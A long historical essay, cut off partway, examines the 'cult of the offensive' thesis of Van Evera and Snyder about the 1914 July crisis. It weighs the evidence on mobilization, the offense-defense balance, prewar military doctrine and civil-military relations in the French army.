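# The cult of the offensive before 1914 and the danger of a false belief in moving first

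## The July crisis of 1914 and the terms of the argument

The cult of the offensive is a name for the belief that the attacker has the advantage in war, which on one account swept Europe in the decades before the First World War. The phrase goes back to Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, who wrote in his memoirs of "le culte de l'offensive". In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Stephen Van Evera (1984) argued that the belief was false and that it was a principal cause of the war because it convinced governments that waiting was too dangerous. Jack Snyder, another American political scientist, published a companion article in the same journal issue on why the armies came to hold this belief. Scholars still dispute Van Evera's theory, and their disagreement centers on details of five weeks in the summer of 1914.

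### From Sarajevo to general war

Europe's great powers were divided between the Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy and the Triple Entente of Russia, France and Britain. Neither bloc was firmly united. Italy stayed neutral when war came, and the British cabinet could not agree to fight for France until the last days of the crisis. Serbia belonged to neither bloc, but Russian leaders saw their country as a protector of Slavic peoples. Serbia had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, and its government hoped to bring in the Serbs who lived under Austro-Hungarian rule.

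On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo. Annika Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, traces the plot to the Black Hand, a secret society of Serbian officers. The head of Serbian military intelligence belonged to it, but the Serbian government had not approved the killing. Several leaders in Vienna had wanted a war with Serbia for years and now saw their chance, but first they needed to know what Germany would do. On 5 July an Austrian envoy, Count Hoyos, brought the question to Berlin, and Kaiser Wilhelm II promised full support even if a war with Russia followed. Historians call this promise the "blank check".

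Austro-Hungarian ministers then drafted an ultimatum that they meant Serbia to refuse. They held it back for more than two weeks, partly because many soldiers were on harvest leave and partly because the French president was about to visit Russia, and they did not want the two allies to discuss it face to face. Their envoy delivered it in Belgrade at six in the evening on 23 July, as the president was leaving for home, and gave Serbia forty-eight hours to reply. Serbia agreed to almost everything, but Austria-Hungary broke off relations anyway. Mombauer stresses that until the ultimatum was delivered, the crisis had been almost entirely a matter between Vienna and Berlin. The other governments had twelve days between the ultimatum and British entry into the war, and most of the steps that matter for the theory happened in that period.

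| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25–26 July | Russia orders preliminary military measures in secret; France begins its own |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Russia orders partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary only |
| 30 July | Russia orders full mobilization |
| 31 July | Germany orders preliminary mobilization and sends ultimata to Russia and France |
| 1 August | Germany orders full mobilization and goes to war with Russia |
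| 2 August | German and French mobilization begins |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium; Britain declares war on Germany |

German troops also entered Luxembourg, on 1 August according to Van Evera and on 2 August according to Mombauer. Throughout, Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, kept proposing a conference. German leaders gave his proposals half-hearted support, and the Austrians did not take them up. Grey could not threaten Germany with British intervention because his cabinet was divided. The invasion of neutral Belgium gave him the reason he needed to intervene.

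Historians have never agreed on how to divide the blame. Mombauer holds that leaders in Vienna and Berlin created the crisis and knowingly risked a European war, while those in St. Petersburg, Paris and London reacted to it. She contrasts her view with that of Christopher Clark, who argued in his 2012 history that all the major actors shared responsibility.

### What mobilization involved

In peacetime, a continental army was a fraction of its wartime size. To go to war, a state had to mobilize, which meant calling up its reservists and moving everyone to the frontier. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, describes what happened when an Austro-Hungarian reservist reported with his yellow call-up card. Officials briefed him, doctors examined him, and the army assigned him to a unit, gave him a uniform and a weapon, and started drilling him. Within a few days,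 and with some confusion, 1.5 million reservists went through this process and joined the 415,000 men already serving.

Railways had made mobilisation much faster by 1914. The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* quotes figures from the historian Martin van Creveld. At the time of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, the record was eight trains a day on a single line and twelve on a double line. By 1914 the numbers were forty and sixty. European track had tripled in length over the same years, to 180,000 miles, and armies could now multiply their strength in about two weeks. The French operation ran from 2 to 18 August and moved more than three million men, according to the encyclopedia article *1914 French mobilization*. At that speed, a general who started a few days late would face an enemy with many more men in place. How much that would have mattered is disputed.

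In principle, a mobilized army could wait at its own frontier while diplomats kept talking, and Russian leaders insisted in July that their early measures did not make war unavoidable. Germany's mobilization order, in German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, is two sentences that direct the army and navy to make ready and name 2 August as the first day. But the German war plan, the work of General Alfred von Schlieffen, left no gap between mobilizing and attacking.

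Germany could mobilize faster than its enemies, but together they could field more men, so the plan was to beat France within weeks and then turn east against Russia. The route into France ran through Belgium and past the fortress of Liège, which controlled a vital railroad junction. The Germans needed its bridges and tunnels intact, so they had to arrive before the Belgians were ready to defend or destroy them. Belgium would start strengthening Liège as soon as it mobilized, and it would mobilize as soon as Germany did. Van Evera explains that special units of the standing army therefore had to attack Belgium and Luxembourg immediately after the mobilization order, long before most reservists had reached their places. The army kept the Liège operation secret even from the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. British leaders did not understand that once Germany mobilized there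 would be no time left for negotiation.

### The offense-defense balance, real and believed

Van Evera applied a six-year-old theory to these events. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) had asked why states that want only to keep what they have still arm against one another and sometimes fight. Part of his answer is the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large could also raid any coast and seize any colony.

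Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether attack or defense has the advantage. Offense has the advantage when a state can destroy an enemy's army and take its land more easily than it can protect its own, and defense has the advantage when the opposite is true.

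Jervis splits the offense-defense balance into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. Suppose the answer is fifty cents. If one side spends $100 million on new forces, the other can restore its safety for $50 million, the first replies with $25 million, and the race dies out. If the answer is two dollars, the same exchange grows from $100 million to $200 million to $400 million. The second question is whether a state does better to strike first with the forces it already has or to wait to be attacked. The answer determines how dangerous a crisis is, and this question is the more important of the two in arguments about July 1914.

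To show why, Jervis borrows a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post, and all of them would rather have stag than anything else. But a hunter who runs off after a rabbit will at least eat, while the others get nothing. Each man's choice depends on what he expects the others to do and on what happens to him if he guesses wrong. If missing one meal would mean starving, he will chase the rabbit even though he prefers venison and mostly trusts his friends. Similarly, a state that can survive being caught unprepared can wait to see what its rival does, but one that thinks it would not survive has to act before it knows.

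Jervis notes that decision makers act on the vulnerability they feel, which may differ from the vulnerability they have. The believed balance between offense and defense therefore shapes decisions before a war, while the real balance becomes clear once the fighting starts. He thought the two differed before 1914. Bismarck's wars had been quick and decisive, with limited losses, and observers assumed the next war would go the same way. This is the short-war belief, the expectation that a European war would be over in weeks or months. People who hold it usually believe in attack as well, although a general could hold either belief without the other.

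Jervis also compares the armies with the navies in the same crisis. He writes that everyone knew submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made it hopeless to attack a fleet in its harbor. Each navy therefore prepared to defend itself, and the fleets faced none of the pressure that pushed the armies toward each other. The contrast is suggestive because the governments and the quarrel were the same, though navies and armies also differed in many other ways.

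### Preemptive and preventive war

A first-move advantage, which writers on AI call a first-mover advantage, is what a side gains by mobilizing or striking before its opponent. According to Van Evera, its size depends on three things: how secretly a state can act, how far a secret start would shift the ratio of forces, and how much territory the better ratio would let it take or hold. If any of these is zero, there is no advantage. The offense-defense balance affects the third. Where defense is strong, an army with a few days' lead has more men at the frontier but still cannot advance far beyond it.

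War is preemptive when one side starts it because it thinks that moving first brings an advantage, or because it fears that the other side is about to move. Mobilization counts as a first move, even if no shot is fired, when it sets off a chain of events that ends in war. The German strike at Liège is an example of preemption for advantage. Germany struck to get there before Belgium could organize a defense, not because it feared a Belgian attack.

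A state starts a preventive war because it expects the balance of power to turn against it over the coming years and prefers to fight now. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, recalled after the war that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, had told him in May 1914 that Russia would complete its armaments in two or three years and that Germany could still match its enemies. According to Jagow, Moltke saw no alternative to a preventive war and wanted a policy that would provoke one soon. Moltke was describing a window, a period of temporary strength or approaching weakness that makes acting now look better than acting later.

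A person can have both motives, as some people did in 1914, but they need different remedies. Proof that Russia would not mobilize that week would have reassured a German who feared losing a race to the frontier, but not one who feared how strong the Russian army would be by 1917.

### A thesis for 1914 and 1984

Van Evera's and Snyder's articles appeared in the summer 1984 issue of *International Security*, in a group of papers on "The Great War and the Nuclear Age" that marked seventy years since Sarajevo. Van Evera, then a research fellow at Harvard, was worried about American nuclear strategy. Under the older doctrine of assured destruction, each superpower deterred the other by remaining able to destroy it even after absorbing a first strike. By the early 1980s, support was growing for a rival approach, counterforce, which called for weapons that could destroy the enemy's missiles before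 launch or limit the damage from those that survived. Van Evera counted missile defense, including the Reagan administration's "Star Wars" program, as offensive because it would weaken the other side's power to retaliate.

He warned that counterforce would bring back the conditions of 1914, with wide windows, tight secrecy and plans that rewarded the side that moved first. He said this would happen whether the superpowers acquired the ability to disarm each other or only believed they had. His history was meant to illustrate the second possibility.

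The articles were still being reprinted after that debate, in an anthology on offense-defense theory whose contents page is available from Harvard's Belfer Center. It includes Jervis among the foundational works and prints Van Evera and Snyder alongside a reply by Scott Sagan, who thought there were better reasons for the offensive plans than a cult. Dividing the thesis into four premises makes it easier to see what its critics deny.

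1. Defenders really had the advantage in 1914. Van Evera credits repeating rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railroads.
2. Leaders believed the opposite. They expected attackers to win, and to win quickly.
3. The belief made moving early look necessary, both within the crisis, where a day's delay seemed dangerous, and over the longer run, where 1914 looked like a better year for war than 1917.
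4. Acting on the belief helped cause the war.

A critic can reject one of these premises and keep the rest. If attackers did have the advantage, the first premise fails, but the third and fourth could still hold. Leaders would have hurried, and the hurry would have led to war, but they would have been right about the danger, so better knowledge of warfare would not have kept them out of war. If leaders understood how strong defense was, the second premise fails, and their hurry needs another explanation.

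The fourth premise has a weaker and a stronger version, and Van Evera uses both. He calls the war preemptive only "in some modest measure". But he also argues that if European leaders had recognized the real power of defense, the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would in all likelihood have been a minor, soon forgotten disturbance. The weaker version needs only some evidence that the belief hastened some decisions. The stronger version requires that the main decisions would have been different without the belief, including Germany's decision to back Austria on 5 July, three weeks before anyone began to mobilize.

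## Did defenders have the advantage in 1914?

Infantrymen on both sides in 1914 could shoot faster, farther and more accurately than their grandfathers had. Better weapons alone therefore do not establish Van Evera's first premise, that defenders had the advantage. For that to be true, the weapons had to help the side that stayed in place more than the side that advanced.

### What the new weapons did

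Attackers usually have to cross open ground, where they are upright, easy to see and badly placed to aim, while a defender can lie behind a bank of earth with only his head and rifle showing. Weapons that fire faster or kill at a greater distance therefore harm attackers more than defenders.

The magazine rifle held several rounds, so a soldier did not have to reload after each shot. The best-known account of its effects came from Jean de Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway financier. *The Future of War in Its Technical Economic and Political Relations*, a translation of the last of his six volumes, appeared in English in 1899 and opened with a long interview by the British journalist W. T. Stead. Bloch told Stead that older bullets flew in a high arc and came down on one spot, so a soldier who misjudged the distance missed. The new bullets were small and fast and flew almost flat, so they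 could hit a man anywhere along a path of a thousand yards or more. A soldier could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, and he carried 170 cartridges, compared with 84 for a Russian soldier in 1877. Smokeless powder hid riflemen, so they could kill men a mile away who neither saw nor heard them.

Machine guns added to the defenders' fire, and because they were heavy, they suited troops who stayed put. Bloch thought rifles mattered more than machine guns, as he believed they had at Omdurman in 1898, when British and Egyptian troops shot down a Sudanese army. Barbed wire kept attackers under fire for longer.

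It is harder to say whether artillery favored attackers or defenders. Quick-firing guns absorbed their own recoil, so crews did not have to re-aim after every shot. The French 75-millimeter gun could fire up to 25 rounds a minute, according to Damien Fenton's *Unjustly Accused*, an article on French doctrine before the war. It could wreck a formation in the open, but its shells were too light and flew too flat to do much harm to men in trenches. To hit them, an army needed heavy guns that could drop shells from above. In 1914 the French had about 3,800 of the 75s and only 389 heavy guns, most of them obsolete.

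Railways carried both sides to the frontier, but beyond it they helped the defender more than the attacker. Lost History's *February 1904* describes how the Germans in 1870 used six lines to bring their troops to the Rhine but had only one line, and later two, to feed them inside France. An invader marches away from his own railways, while a retreating defender falls back toward his and can use them to shift troops along the front.

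### A forecast of deadlock

Bloch worked out from these weapons what a war between the great alliances would look like, with about ten million men under arms. Sharpshooters would search for each other's outposts, and then the artillery would open fire at four or five miles. When the infantry advanced, both sides' fire would sweep a belt about a thousand paces wide in which nobody could live. The survivors would dig, and "the spade will be as indispensable to a soldier as his rifle". Flanking attacks would do no better, since a small company could hold off a larger force until help came. Battles would last for days and settle nothing. Eventually hunger and bankruptcy would break up the societies behind the armies. Bloch called such a war impossible, meaning that it would be suicide even for the winner, but he did not deny that governments might start one.

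His figures for the defender's advantage are rough. He said that 100 men in a trench could put 336 out of 400 attackers out of action while they crossed 300 yards, and that an attacker needed odds of at least eight to one. These estimates do not fit together well. If the 100 men stopped 336 out of 500 attackers, odds of only five to one, the remaining 164 would still outnumber them at the trench. He also told Stead that French artillery had become 116 times as deadly since 1870, and a moment later that a battery had become twelve to fifteen times as powerful.

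Even so, the direction of the change was clear, and not only to soldiers. In November 1899 a reviewer in The Spectator saw no reason to doubt the claim that the current rifle was five times as deadly as the French rifle of 1870. Brian Bond (1999), in *The Approach to “Total War” 1890-1918*, agrees with Bloch that firepower had given defenders an advantage and that a long, static war would probably result. But he thinks Bloch was wrong to treat the belt of fire as impassable, because Japanese infantry crossed it in 1904.

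### Lessons from South Africa and Manchuria

In December 1899, two months into the Boer War, Boer riflemen who were dug in and out of sight stopped a British frontal attack at Colenso. Bloch spent much of his remaining life studying the war and lectured about it to British officers in London in 1901. He said the Boers had succeeded because they adapted to the new conditions, not because of the terrain or unusually good marksmanship. But Britain eventually won with a far larger army, and a skeptical general could say that he had little to learn about war in Europe from a campaign against mounted farmers.

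The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905 was harder to dismiss. According to RealClearHistory's *Japan's Opening Volley* (2018), it had the trenches, barbed wire, machine guns and rapid artillery fire now associated with the Western Front. But the Japanese did most of the attacking and won, which was hard to square with the view that defense had become unbeatable. Roads to the Great War's *Now all roads lead to France and heavy is the tread* (2020) says European soldiers took this as proof that high morale could overcome firepower, a doctrine that the Boer War had shaken.

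General Ian Hamilton, who watched the Japanese fight the Russians in Manchuria, reported that disciplined infantry could still take entrenched positions. RealClearHistory's *Bias, Rejection of Military History Stunts Growth* (2022) replies that these attacks succeeded partly because the Russian generals were incompetent, and that the attackers suffered terrible losses and often could not exploit their gains. Had Hamilton been at the siege of Port Arthur, farther south, he would have seen wire, machine guns and artillery stop Japanese infantry.

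The Japanese victories also decided less than they seemed to. At Mukden, the largest battle, each side had about 300,000 men, by Lost History's count. The Russians lost and retreated, but had assembled about 600,000 men in the theater before the truce. Japan had beaten the Russian army repeatedly without destroying it, and Russia made peace after losing its fleet and while facing a revolution at home. A fair-minded observer could have concluded that good infantry could advance through defensive fire with terrible losses, and that doing so might not end a war.

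Ferdinand Foch, who had taught at the French war college and would command the Allied armies in 1918, understood much of this. In a preface to the third edition of his lectures, *Des principes de la guerre* (Foch, 1911), he wrote that defenders now dug in or made themselves invisible, and that the battlefield began five or six kilometers from the enemy's position. He noted that battles had become assaults on fortified lines, that fronts had grown past 100 kilometers, and that siege methods had returned, including hand grenades and sheltered approaches. He thought an attacker's best chance was to go around the end of the enemy's line, but he saw that defenders could now block this more easily too, so each side would extend its front to match the other's. He still concluded that the principles of war had not changed.

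### Two thousand men against one thousand

The lectures Foch gave in 1900 contain a short calculation meant to prove that better firearms help the attacker. Van Evera retells it as a claim about machine guns, but Foch was writing about rifles. He supposed that two battalions attack one, with 1,000 men in each. If each man fires one round a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. At ten rounds a minute they fire 10,000 more, and Foch took this as a growing advantage for the attack. The table gives his figures, followed by the number of bullets fired at each man.

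| | 1 round a minute | 10 rounds a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Bullets from 2,000 attackers | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Bullets from 1,000 defenders | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Surplus for the attackers | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Bullets for each defender | 2 | 20 |
| Bullets for each attacker | 0.5 | 5 |

The surplus grows only because both totals grow. Each defender faces four times as many bullets as each attacker at both the slow and fast rates.

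Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, gave this kind of reasoning a general form in 1914. To illustrate his square law with the same battalions, let A be the number of attackers still fighting and D the number of defenders. Each attacker disables *a* defenders a minute, and each defender disables *b* attackers. The attackers then lose *b*D men a minute, the defenders lose *a*A, and the quantity *a*A² − *b*D² stays constant until one side has nobody left. If it is positive, the attackers win. The numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more bullets and spreads the enemy's bullets over more men.

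If 2,000 attackers fight 1,000 defenders and every man is equally effective, the attackers wipe out the defenders and have the square root of 2,000² − 1,000² left, which is about 1,732 men. If everyone fires ten times as fast, *a* (each attacker's effectiveness) and *b* (each defender's) are both ten times as large, and the attackers still finish with about 1,732 men, but in a tenth of the time. The defenders reach parity when *b* × 1,000² equals *a* × 2,000², so each defender must be four times as effective as an attacker.

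The question is then whether one man in a trench is worth four in the open, which Foch's calculation in his lectures leaves out. He did add that the attackers would have to take more care in bringing up their 2,000 rifles, but he put no number on the difficulty and assumed that they would still have the advantage.

Bloch estimated that 100 defenders in a trench would hit 336 of 400 attackers as they crossed the ground in front of it. If the defenders' rifles had fired a tenth as fast and the hits had fallen in proportion, they would have hit about 34 men, and 366 would have reached the trench. Faster fire changes the result in this case because only the defenders are shooting effectively while the attackers cross.

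This is a simplification, since attackers can pin defenders down with their own fire, as Foch knew. Fenton notes that Foch wanted a "storm of bullets" before every rush and close cooperation between infantry and artillery, and that he warned that a few men with quick-firing weapons could easily block a covered approach. Fenton considers the faith in numbers the one real mistake in Foch's book.

### Winning battles and winning wars

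A defender can have the advantage in a firefight without having it in a campaign. Friedrich von Bernhardi, a German general and popular writer, said before the war that defense was the stronger form of fighting but attack was superior in the conduct of war as a whole. Van Evera cites this as an example of an officer resisting the obvious conclusion. The first two months of the war support Bernhardi more than Van Evera's reading suggests.

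By the end of August 1914, after less than two weeks of real fighting, the French army had suffered just over 210,000 casualties, according to Fenton. These included 4,778 officers, a tenth of the army's total. Charles de Gaulle, then a junior officer, wrote that "not all the courage in the world could withstand this fire".

Those losses show what modern weapons did to infantry that attacked in the open without enough heavy guns, but not that every attack was bound to fail. The Germans were attacking in the same weeks and winning. In about a month they marched through Belgium and northern France to the Marne, within reach of Paris. They could do this because their route took them around the French fortresses and the strongest French armies.

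But the farther the Germans marched, the longer their supply lines grew, while the French moved troops toward Paris by rail. Between 6 and 9 September the French and British stopped them on the Marne. Each side then tried to get round the other's northern flank, much as the 1911 preface had described, until both reached the sea. With no flank left to turn, the front moved little for more than three years. Bond reports that General Colmar von der Goltz had already calculated in 1883 that the French and German armies, once fully mobilized, would not have enough room to maneuver in the west.

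The Eastern Front was much longer than the Western Front and had fewer men per kilometer, and armies there moved much more. In 1915 the Germans drove the Russians out of Poland. A wartime essay reprinted by HackerNoon attributed the German success to the failure of Russia's munitions supply and called it a lapse into an older style of war. By the time of the essay, the Russians had dug in again with fresh supplies, and the Germans had a longer supply line to maintain. In *The Great War*, Michael Howard concludes from the fighting of 1914 and 1915, especially in the east, that even spectacular battlefield victories could not decide the war by themselves.

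A model from a different field may help explain why the two fronts differed. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) includes a simple model of a ground invasion in which adding resources on both sides favors the attacker when resources are low and the defender once they are high. A plausible reading for 1914 is that extra troops help an attacker exploit gaps in a thin line, but mostly make a line that is already full harder to break. If that is right, the same rifles and guns could favor the attacker in Poland, where the lines were thinner, and the defender in Flanders, where they were denser.

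### Can anyone measure the balance?

Jack Levy in 1984, Jonathan Shimshoni in 1990 and Stephen Biddle in later work questioned whether anyone can measure the offense-defense balance separately from the skill, doctrine and plans of the armies involved. Within a year or so, similar weapons produced a French defeat in Lorraine, a German advance through Belgium, a deadlock in Flanders and a mobile campaign in Poland. The Japanese did well in Manchuria partly because their opponents were poorly led. The technology for heavy guns existed in 1914, but the French lacked them because their army had preferred light ones. The reasoning also becomes circular if historians conclude from the attackers' defeat that defense had the advantage, then use that advantage to explain the defeat.

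Sean Lynn-Jones answered the critics in 1995, and in 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann tried to show how to measure the balance. They hold skill equal, assume both sides use their forces as well as they can, and ask how much more the attacker would have to spend to succeed. This is close to Jervis's question about what it costs to offset each dollar of a rival's spending. The answer is an estimate of how a contest would go under stated conditions, so one surprising battle does not refute it.

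The Western Front after 1914 comes fairly close to such a test. The French attacked in 1915, the Germans at Verdun and the British and French on the Somme in 1916, and the French again under General Robert Nivelle in April 1917. None of these offensives achieved a breakthrough that won the war, and the armies that failed in attack usually held when they were attacked. Differences in skill cannot easily explain why each side did worse when attacking. Critics can point to 1918, when the front moved again. By then the armies had tanks and many more guns and aircraft, but they had also learned to fight differently, and it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

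Van Evera later adopted a much broader definition of the offense-defense balance, which combines military technology and doctrine with geography, the structure of societies, and diplomacy, including the tendency of outside powers to join the weaker side. This strengthens his case about 1914 in one respect, because Germany had to defeat France, Russia and eventually Britain, which made conquest hard however well its infantry attacked. But the definition also makes the real balance depend partly on what people believed. Because the French army believed in attack, it sent many of its best troops toward Alsace and Lorraine while the Germans were coming through Belgium, which made the German attack more likely to succeed. If doctrine is part of the balance, the French belief in attack helped shift it toward the offense.

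Defenders therefore had the advantage in two respects. Infantry that attacked prepared defenders usually suffered losses far out of proportion to its gains, and no great power could count on conquering another in a single campaign. But attackers could still seize territory in the opening weeks. The Germans took nearly all of Belgium and a valuable part of northern France by moving quickly, and the Allies needed four years to get them back, so even a general who fully understood trench warfare could have wanted to reach Liège first.

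## What armies believed about attack, and why

The second premise is that European leaders thought attack had the advantage. The war plans alone cannot establish this, because Liège gave even a cautious general a reason to hurry. Van Evera supports the premise mainly with prewar quotations, grouped by country.

### Generals and politicians on attack

In Germany, Schlieffen wrote that "attack is the best defense", and Moltke endorsed the principle. August von Keim, who founded a pressure group, the Army League, said the offensive was the only way to be sure of victory. During the July crisis, the Bavarian envoy in Berlin reported that the General Staff expected to beat France within four weeks.

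Van Evera also points to a political belief that could make conquest look easy even to someone who had studied the machine gun closely. Many Germans thought other states would give way to a strong attacker, or even join it, instead of uniting against it. Jagow expected the German fleet to make Britain hesitate to help France, and as late as 3 August Moltke hoped Belgium would come to terms once it saw how serious its position was.

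French rhetoric was more extreme. In 1912 Joffre said that the French army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive". President Armand Fallières declared that only attack suited the temperament of French soldiers, and Joffre's deputy, General de Castelnau, said he could conquer Europe with 700,000 men. In the memoirs that gave the cult its name, Joffre also wrote of a "mystique" of the offensive and called it somewhat unreasoning. He was well placed to know, but the memoirs came out in 1932, long after the attacks he ordered in August 1914 had failed. He had an obvious reason to remember his policy as a mood that had carried everyone along.

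Van Evera finds a milder cult of the offensive in Britain and Russia. General W. G. Knox wrote that the British never found defense acceptable and hardly studied it, and General R. C. B. Haking said that attack would win "as sure as there is a sun in the heavens". The Russian evidence is thinner. In 1909 General Vladimir Sukhomlinov said that Russia's enemies were preparing rapid and decisive blows and that Russia must follow their example, which is an argument for keeping up with rivals. In 1913 a secret magazine of the Russian general staff predicted that the Austro-Hungarian army would fall apart after its first great defeats, but it based this on the army's mix of nationalities, so the prediction is weak evidence of a general belief in attack.

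### How much the quotations prove

Van Evera concedes that his quotations on German expansion came chiefly from hawks. He says they reflected widely held assumptions, but he does not try to count the people who disagreed. According to his footnotes, several of the German quotations, including Keim's, come from *Conquest and Kultur*, which the American government printed in 1917, and one comes from *501 Gems of German Thought*, published in London in 1916. Both countries were then at war with Germany, so the editors had good reason to pick the most alarming sentences they could find. The quotations may well be accurate, but they cannot show how common such views were.

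The audience for a statement also matters, because leaders may tell soldiers things they don't believe. In early August 1914 the Kaiser told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves had fallen, which a ruler might say whatever he expected. A general who needs infantry to charge has to praise charging, even if he doubts it will work.

Some of the evidence is indirect. Bülow, a former German chancellor, wrote that in the struggle between nationalities one nation is the hammer and the other the anvil. Van Evera reasons that anyone who talks this way must assume that attack is strong, because states that could easily defend themselves would not have to grow or die. The inference is logical, but Bülow may never have thought it through. A person can also believe that nations fight for survival while expecting the fight to be long and even.

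According to Van Evera, Bernhardi and other officers thought that defense was stronger in battle but attack was stronger in war, so the second premise should be about campaigns. Most of these men needed to believe only that an army could win a war by attacking at the right moment, not that a battalion could easily take a trench.

The armies' actions are better evidence of what they believed about attack than their generals' statements. In August 1914 Germany, France, Russia and Austria-Hungary all attacked and suffered enormous casualties, which suggests that they thought attacking was better than waiting. But Sagan objects that an army may attack to save an ally, and the political scientist Keir Lieber argues that German leaders knew what kind of war they were choosing.

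### Morale against firepower

*Men against Fire* (Howard, 1984), an essay in the same journal issue as Van Evera's, explains much of this language. As Koenigsberg summarizes the argument in *Review Essay of Military Strategy*, the doctrine of attack grew out of a worry about morale. Officers knew that an advance under modern fire would kill a great many men, and they wanted to know how to make the rest keep going.

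The worry was greater because so many of the soldiers would be reservists called up from civilian life. Wilhelm Balck, a German writer on tactics, wrote in 1911 that rising standards of living strengthened the instinct of self-preservation and weakened the spirit of self-sacrifice. Japan's victories in Manchuria seemed to offer an answer, because its infantry had finished long advances with the bayonet even when fire destroyed whole units. One British theorist concluded that "no duty, however difficult, should be regarded as impossible" for well-trained infantry with good morale. Alexei Kuropatkin, the defeated Russian commander, blamed the loss on his country's inferior moral strength. Observers credited Japan's success to the discipline of the whole nation, and one of them, Ian Hamilton, came home wanting to teach British children to revere the patriotism of their ancestors.

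Bailey, writing about the lessons of that war, finds that armies repeated the maxim that "the moral is to the physical as three to one" and criticized Bloch for ignoring the human spirit. He thinks this distracted them from more obvious lessons about organizing their physical strength. The interest in the human spirit lasted until the First World War. Fuller (1914) discussed the problem "from a psychological standpoint" in *The Procedure of the Infantry Attack* that July.

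*The 'Cult of the Offensive' Revisited* (2002) defends these officers more fully. It argues that they had a compelling military reason to stress the offensive spirit after Manchuria. In its account, they did not expect courage alone to beat machine guns, but wanted soldiers steady enough to use powerful new weapons while under fire from the same weapons. The historian Antulio Echevarria defends the German theorists in similar terms, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *After Clausewitz*, which describes his book. He rejects the old picture of them as narrow men attached to Napoleon's way of war.

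Howard's account fits some of Van Evera's own evidence better than Van Evera's does. Van Evera quotes British regulations and senior officers on how modern conditions had "enormously increased the value of moral quality", a claim that makes sense only if the writer knew that modern fire was harder to face. The officers Howard describes had a fair idea of the casualties an attack would bring, but they overestimated what it would gain, since even the Japanese had not destroyed the Russian army. They thought conquest was possible for a nation willing to accept the losses. That belief is weaker than the one Van Evera usually describes, that conquest was easy, but it was strong enough to produce the plans of 1914.

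### What an army gains from attack

Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, looks inside the armies for the reason one after another turned to offensive plans between the early 1890s and 1913. The quotations and the lessons of Manchuria do not explain the change, and Germany changed its plans before the Japanese had fought anyone in Manchuria. Snyder developed the argument at book length in *The Ideology of the Offensive*, with two chapters each on France, Germany and Russia.

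Snyder notes that the general staffs had good warning that an offensive could fail. Schlieffen's war games indicated that the French could defeat a German offensive by moving troops by rail, as Joffre did in 1914, and that German troops could stop a Russian offensive in the same way. The armies kept their offensive plans anyway, and Snyder thinks they did so because the plans suited them as organizations.

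Armies favoured attack partly because it was easier to plan. An attacker chooses the place and the day, so his staff can settle the routes, trains and objectives years ahead, whereas a defender has to wait to see where the enemy comes and then improvise. Staff officers dislike uncertainty, and an offensive plan seems to remove much of it. It also keeps civilians out, because diplomats have nothing to do during an operation that will decide the war in a few weeks. The Strategy Bridge's *A Re-Examination of the Schlieffen Plan* quotes Snyder as saying that governments are most likely to leave generals alone when the aim is to disarm the enemy quickly.

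Money and status also gave armies reasons to favor attack. A short, victorious war offers taxpayers "a demonstrable return on the nation's investment in military capability", while a long defensive one offers them very little. The Strategy Bridge also quotes the historian Stig Förster, who says the German General Staff could not accept that war had stopped being a usable policy without the whole army losing its elevated place in society. Snyder adds that officers learn to expect war. Anyone who is sure war is coming will want to fight before the enemy gets stronger.

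All this would explain why officers recommended attack, but they may not have believed their own advice. Van Evera (2001), in *Militarism*, offers an account of how they could have come to believe it. He argues that armies want size, wealth, autonomy and prestige rather than war, and cites a tsarist officer who complained that war "spoils the armies". To get what they want, armies persuade civilians that enemies are hostile, that conquest is easy and that moving first brings an advantage. The civilians may then start a war that the army never asked for. Or the army may hear its own message so often that it comes to believe it, which Van Evera calls "blowback". It is hard to prove that this happened to a particular general, and without it, organizational interest explains only what officers said, not what they believed.

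Armies always have these interests, so the interests cannot explain why doctrine changed when it did. Snyder argues that civilians normally limit the bias, but that it grows when they know too little about war to judge a plan, or when they and the officers no longer trust each other. He describes three armies in which he thinks this happened.

### The French army after Dreyfus

French soldiers and politicians worked together fairly well for most of the 1880s and 1890s. Civilian leaders such as Charles de Freycinet respected the army, paid for what it needed and persuaded it to accept three-year service. The war plans of those years mixed defense with attack.

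The Dreyfus affair ended the trust between republicans and the army. In 1894 a court-martial relied on false evidence to convict Captain Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer, of spying for Germany, and the quarrel over his innocence divided France until a court cleared him in 1906. Republicans concluded that the army did not answer to civilian authority, while officers resented outside interference. A new Radical government and its war minister, Louis André, promoted commanders for their politics, limited officers' disciplinary powers, cut conscription to two years and wanted reservists to play a larger part in war plans.

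Snyder's explanation depends on an assumption both camps shared, that short-service conscripts and reservists could defend a position but only disciplined, long-serving troops could attack. An offensive strategy therefore required professionals and longer service, while the Radicals' army would be enough for defense. Officers around Colonel Louis Loyzeau de Grandmaison took up an older argument for all-out attack, and Snyder sees this as a way of protecting the army they wanted to keep.

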